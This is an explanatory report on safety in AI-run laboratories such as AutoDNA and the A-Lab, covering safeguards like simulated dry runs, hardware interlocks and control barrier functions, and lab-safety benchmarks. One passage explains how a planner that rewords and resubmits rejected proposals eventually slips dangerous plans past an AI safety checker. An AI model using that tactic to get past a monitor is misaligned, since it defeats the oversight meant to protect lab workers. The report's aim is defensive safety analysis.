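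### AutoDNA and its human helpers

AutoDNA is a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with more than 20 types of instruments. Wu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and a central planner assigns the work to separate language-model agents, which search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code and run the hardware. *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (网易科技 [NetEase Technology], 2026) explains that the software reduces each instrument to a few basic commands. A pipette, for instance, has "transfer" and "mix" commands, so the agent that writes the code doesn't have to control the pipette's motors.

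AutoDNA runs the code in a simulation before any hardware moves. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and labware positions. In one experiment, it caught a program that would have read fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument.

In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a sentence attributed to Stephen Hawking in DNA. It synthesized 78 strands, sequenced them and recovered the text exactly, in 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware steps. Staff cleared away waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. According to VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026), they replaced buffer solution and tubes and added 108 pipette tips. The article also identifies the underlying model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

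Besides restocking the laboratory, people built and configured it, prepared reagents and interpreted some of the results, and "a few equipment failures" required human help (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). A model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, might write fewer faulty programs, but it would still need physical help to clear a jammed instrument.

A long run needs very reliable steps. If each step failed independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a run of 11,382 steps would average about 11 failures. For an even chance of no failures, the rate would have to be about 1 in 16,000. "A few" failures is therefore compatible with good equipment, but too vague for another laboratory to plan with. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that researchers publish each step's error rate, how the system failed and whether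 it recovered.

The demonstrations also posed little danger. They involved only nucleic acids, not living cells or animals, so most mistakes would have wasted reagents and time. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, whom Turner quotes, objected that users set up the operation and then can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

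### Dangerous conditions, failed experiments and faulty equipment

In chemistry and materials science, the main risks are toxic emissions, fires and explosions, according to the policy review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. It adds that the small quantities in these laboratories limit the scale of most incidents. They don't make incidents less frequent, though, and a laboratory that runs hundreds of small reactions a day may keep large stocks of reagents nearby. Small quantities also offer less protection in biology, because an escaped pathogen can multiply.

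The perspective *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) considers accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. It compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and argues that safety must come to the forefront of research as the laboratories take on more chemical processes. In its view, then, current safeguards lag behind what the robots can do.

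Failed experiments are much more common than accidents. The A-Lab first reported failing to make 17 of its 58 target compounds, and researchers in the GPT-5 project were surprised when their first results showed any protein at all. Such failures usually waste time and materials, but *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that an agent that trusts a poor prediction may either waste hours of robot time or trigger hazardous conditions. If a laboratory records both outcomes as "failed", that label gives its learner no basis for avoiding fires more than wasted powder.

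Faulty equipment can also corrupt the data. If a level sensor sticks at "full" after a bottle has run dry, the robot pipettes air and the software records a yield of zero. The learner then scores the recipe as bad and avoids similar ones, so it may never collect the results that would expose the mistake. In a randomized series of experiments, later repeats would probably reveal it.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

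The best-known error in interpreting results concerns the A-Lab, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Chemistry World recounts that the team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days, a 71% success rate. Outside researchers then concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

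The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares the measured pattern with the pattern expected for the target. Two structures can give similar patterns, for example when two metals occupy the same positions at random in one and in a fixed order in the other. In their critique, Leeman and colleagues argued that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

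Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in an *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the patterns for the other 40 by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 compounds and found the evidence for the other four inconclusive. If the removed compound is also excluded from the number of attempts, the success rate falls to 36 out of 57, or 63%. Reviewers assessed the new analysis after publication.

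The correction also changed the claim of novelty. Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Better diffraction data can settle what is in a crucible, but only a search of earlier work can show whether someone had made it before. The A-Lab did fairly well on the first question, even on a strict count, but the original claim of discovery did not hold up.

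Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* concludes that people still have to verify what the machines produce. Verification matters for the theorems too, because conformal methods are calibrated on recorded outcomes. Suppose the software reports 90 successes and 10 failures in 100 syntheses, but one in ten of the reported successes is wrong. Then 19 syntheses actually failed, almost twice as many as a 10% tolerance allows, and the calibration can't detect the nine unreported failures.

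A laboratory can estimate this error by having a specialist check a random sample of readings. If 50 checks find no mistakes, the error rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. The sample must be random because a specialist who checks only the readings that the software marks as doubtful will miss errors in the readings it doesn't mark.

### Which errors each safeguard catches

Laboratories can combine several safeguards, which work at different points between the plan and the result.

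| Safeguard | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Does it bound a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits coded in advance | settings and mixtures on a list | hazards nobody listed | no, it blocks listed cases |
| Learned feasibility model | recipes that resemble past failures | new kinds of failure | only if its probabilities are right |
| Human approval | plans that a specialist recognizes as dangerous | faults after approval | no, unless someone measures the reviewer's misses |
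| Simulated dry run | missing samples, overfull tubes, steps in the wrong order | chemistry and faults outside the simulator | no, it blocks errors it can represent |
| Hardware interlock | a measured signal passing its limit | hazards without a sensor | only with a tested failure rate and a known rate of dangerous conditions |

Coded limits are reliable for simple cases, such as a furnace's maximum temperature. Chemical mixtures are harder to list. A store of 200 reagents has 19,900 possible pairs, which a team could screen against known incompatibilities. But it has about 1.3 million combinations of three, and temperature, concentration and the order of mixing may also matter.

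Learned feasibility models are meant for limits that researchers cannot specify in advance. Hickman and colleagues train a Gaussian process classifier on successes and failures during the run and combine its predictions with those of the usual model of the objective. They tested such methods on mathematical functions and on simulated searches for stable perovskites (a family of crystals) and for drug molecules that chemists could make.

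One rule for choosing the next experiment multiplies a recipe's expected improvement by its predicted probability of working. If recipe A has an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of working, it scores 3. Recipe B, with an expected improvement of 4 and a 90% chance, scores 3.6, so the learner runs B. But if A's expected improvement were 20, it would score 6, and the learner would choose it despite a 70% chance of failure. That is sensible if a failure only wastes some powder, but not if it might start a fire. Setting a high enough minimum probability of success would rule A out, but the true failure rate would still depend on how well the classifier predicts failures, which it can't learn to do without examples of them.

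These laboratories run experiments so quickly that people would struggle to approve each one. The GPT-5 project tested roughly 600 mixtures a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take ten hours a day, and a minute isn't long enough to think through an unfamiliar reaction. It is more realistic for people to approve a range of ingredients and concentrations once, then review only the experiments outside it.

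AutoDNA's dry run is well suited to catching mistakes in code, because volumes and positions follow simple rules that a simulator can reproduce. The simulator won't predict an unexpected gas unless someone has programmed the chemistry that produces it. It also can't detect that a technician has put the wrong bottle in the rack.

Like the shut-off system on the proton accelerator, a hardware interlock works independently of the experimental plan. For example, a pressure switch cuts the heating when the pressure is too high, whether the cause is a bad recipe or a broken valve. The laboratory still needs to test the switch regularly, and *The ADePT framework* calls for validated stop functions and a formal safety case for equipment that runs unattended.

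Some hazards can't be detected with a simple switch. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses colour, depth and infrared cameras to look for fires, injured workers and missing protective equipment. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then determines whether to sound a warning or move robots away. Keeping robots away from fires matters because their lithium batteries are flammable.

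In tests on data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, the system scored 88% on spotting possible hazards and 95% on decisions. If those scores are the probabilities of getting each stage right, and errors in the two stages are independent, the system would handle about 84% of hazards correctly. That would make it useful as an additional check, but the rate is far too low for it to be the only protection against fire.

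### What Safe-SDL proposes

*Safe-SDL* (2026) combines several of these safeguards in one design for laboratories where AI plans the experiments. The design mainly addresses the risk that a language model will write a program that has no syntax errors but is physically dangerous. It therefore places a safety layer between the planner and the equipment, so that safety doesn't depend on the plan being right.

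The safety layer starts with an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars. Engineers write a list of conditions cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and inventories. For example, cᵢ(x) might be the temperature minus 180 °C, which limits the temperature to 180 °C. Another condition might restrict which chemicals may come into contact. The laboratory may operate only while every condition holds.

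A limit alone may come too late, because a hot reactor keeps heating after someone turns the power off. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds control barrier functions, which slow the system down as it approaches a limit. If h is the safety margin, the simplest version requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the margin gets to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. When the planner's command would break this rule, the software replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

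If the second reactor has a pressure margin of 2 bar and γ is 0.1 per minute, the pressure may initially rise by at most 0.2 bar per minute. If the planner keeps commanding more heat than the rule allows, the margin falls to 0.74 bar after ten minutes, and the limit falls to 0.07 bar per minute. Because the limit shrinks in proportion to the margin, in theory the margin never reaches zero.

This guarantee requires a model of how the reactor behaves on its own and how it responds to commands. If an unmodelled side reaction raises the pressure by another 0.1 bar per minute, the margin runs out after 11 minutes and the pressure eventually settles 1 bar above the limit, even if the gauge is perfect. SafeOpt would have a similar problem if its Lipschitz constant were too small, but it at least learns the margin from experiments, whereas a control barrier function enforces a margin that engineers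 have already described.

Laboratory commands also come in separate steps, and conditions can change between them. To address this, *Safe-SDL* proposes a procedure called CRUTD, adapted from databases. For each operation, the software creates a request, reads the current state and reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, tests the simulated result against the safety conditions, carries out the operation under monitoring, and confirms the final state. If any stage fails, the software aborts the operation, logs what happened and rolls back. This procedure should prevent two programs from using the same instrument at once. But a robot can't unmix two liquids the way a database can restore a deleted record, so a rollback after the physical step can only bring the equipment to a safe stop.

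The mathematics of control barrier functions is well established, but whether it will keep a real laboratory safe is an engineering question. As evidence, *Safe-SDL* analyses two existing systems, UniLabOS and Osprey, and argues that they already follow some of its principles. It also reports that current language models make significant errors on LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety. The existing systems suggest that parts of the design can be built, and the test results show why a planner needs checking. Neither kind of evidence measures how many accidents the complete design would prevent.

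### Tests of what language models know about safety

LabSafety Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which a model must identify hazards or predict the consequences of an action. None of the 19 models in the published results scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

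Even a perfect score on the test would not bound the risk of an experiment that a learner chooses, because the test measures average performance on questions that experts wrote and could answer. A learner searching for a new material seeks out untried conditions, where the experts may not know the answer either.

If a planner revises and resubmits rejected plans, more of the dangerous ones get through. Suppose a language model checks protocols and catches 99% of dangerous ones. If the planner makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are dangerous, an average of 0.5 gets through. Now suppose the planner rewords and resubmits each rejected proposal, for up to ten attempts in total, and the checker's mistakes are independent. Each dangerous idea then has a 9.6% chance of passing, and an average of almost five get through. The checker is equally accurate on every attempt, but the planner keeps trying until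 the checker makes a mistake, much as an optimizer picks the setting whose estimate looks best partly by chance.

A model also has to apply safety rules when it controls equipment. It may know that mixing bleach and acid releases chlorine, and still write a program that takes acid from the position where the water should be. Multiple-choice questions can't reveal that kind of error. A better test would have the model run many complete experiments in a simulated laboratory, including some with mislabelled bottles and broken sensors, and count its dangerous actions. This would give a failure rate for those simulated conditions, which engineers could compare with the highest rate they would accept.

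### Where the theorems' inputs exist

The safe-set and conformal methods need information that these laboratories only partly have. SafeOpt, for example, needs a safety signal that it can measure before anything goes wrong. Reactor pressure works well because it rises towards its limit, but a yes-or-no signal such as "no fire" is poor because it may be the same for a very safe experiment and one that almost ignited. Contamination in a DNA sample may become visible only when the laboratory sequences it, which is too late to prevent it.

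A seed set is easier to find. AutoDNA's test for African swine fever virus used a commercial kit with specified volumes and an incubation temperature of 39 °C, and such a procedure is a reasonable starting point. Moving away from it safely is harder because SafeOpt requires a measure of distance between settings. This is simple for 39 and 41 °C, but AutoDNA also tested different buffers and surfactants when improving its DNA synthesis. There is no obvious distance between two surfactants that limits how differently they can behave, so a Lipschitz constant is of little help there.

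Conformal policy control requires the probability that the software chooses each experiment, rather than such a distance. A Bayesian optimizer that draws from a list can provide this probability. It is harder to get from a language model because many different texts can describe the same experiment. A protein sequence has only one spelling, but for a laboratory protocol the software would have to add up the probabilities of every wording that leads to the same actions, and in AutoDNA several agents contribute to the wording.

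A laboratory could avoid this by having the language model write a fixed menu of experiments before the run and a simpler program choose from it with known probabilities. The laboratory would lose some of the model's ability to invent new experiments in response to results, which is the main reason to use one. This loss is small in a project like GPT-5's protein mixtures, where the ingredients can stay the same and only their amounts need to change. Failures there are also inexpensive and numerous, so the laboratory could collect the 999 calibration experiments that a tolerance of 0.001 requires in about two days, provided it drew them from a trusted policy.

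Every method also needs someone to specify the hazard. If the loss counts only failed syntheses, a successful synthesis with a toxic by-product has a loss of zero. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou similarly distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity. AutoDNA's simulation can check whether a program will work, but a program that works may still make something dangerous. Zou therefore wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them. Turner would test that screening on the complete system, with agents that can act as well as write.
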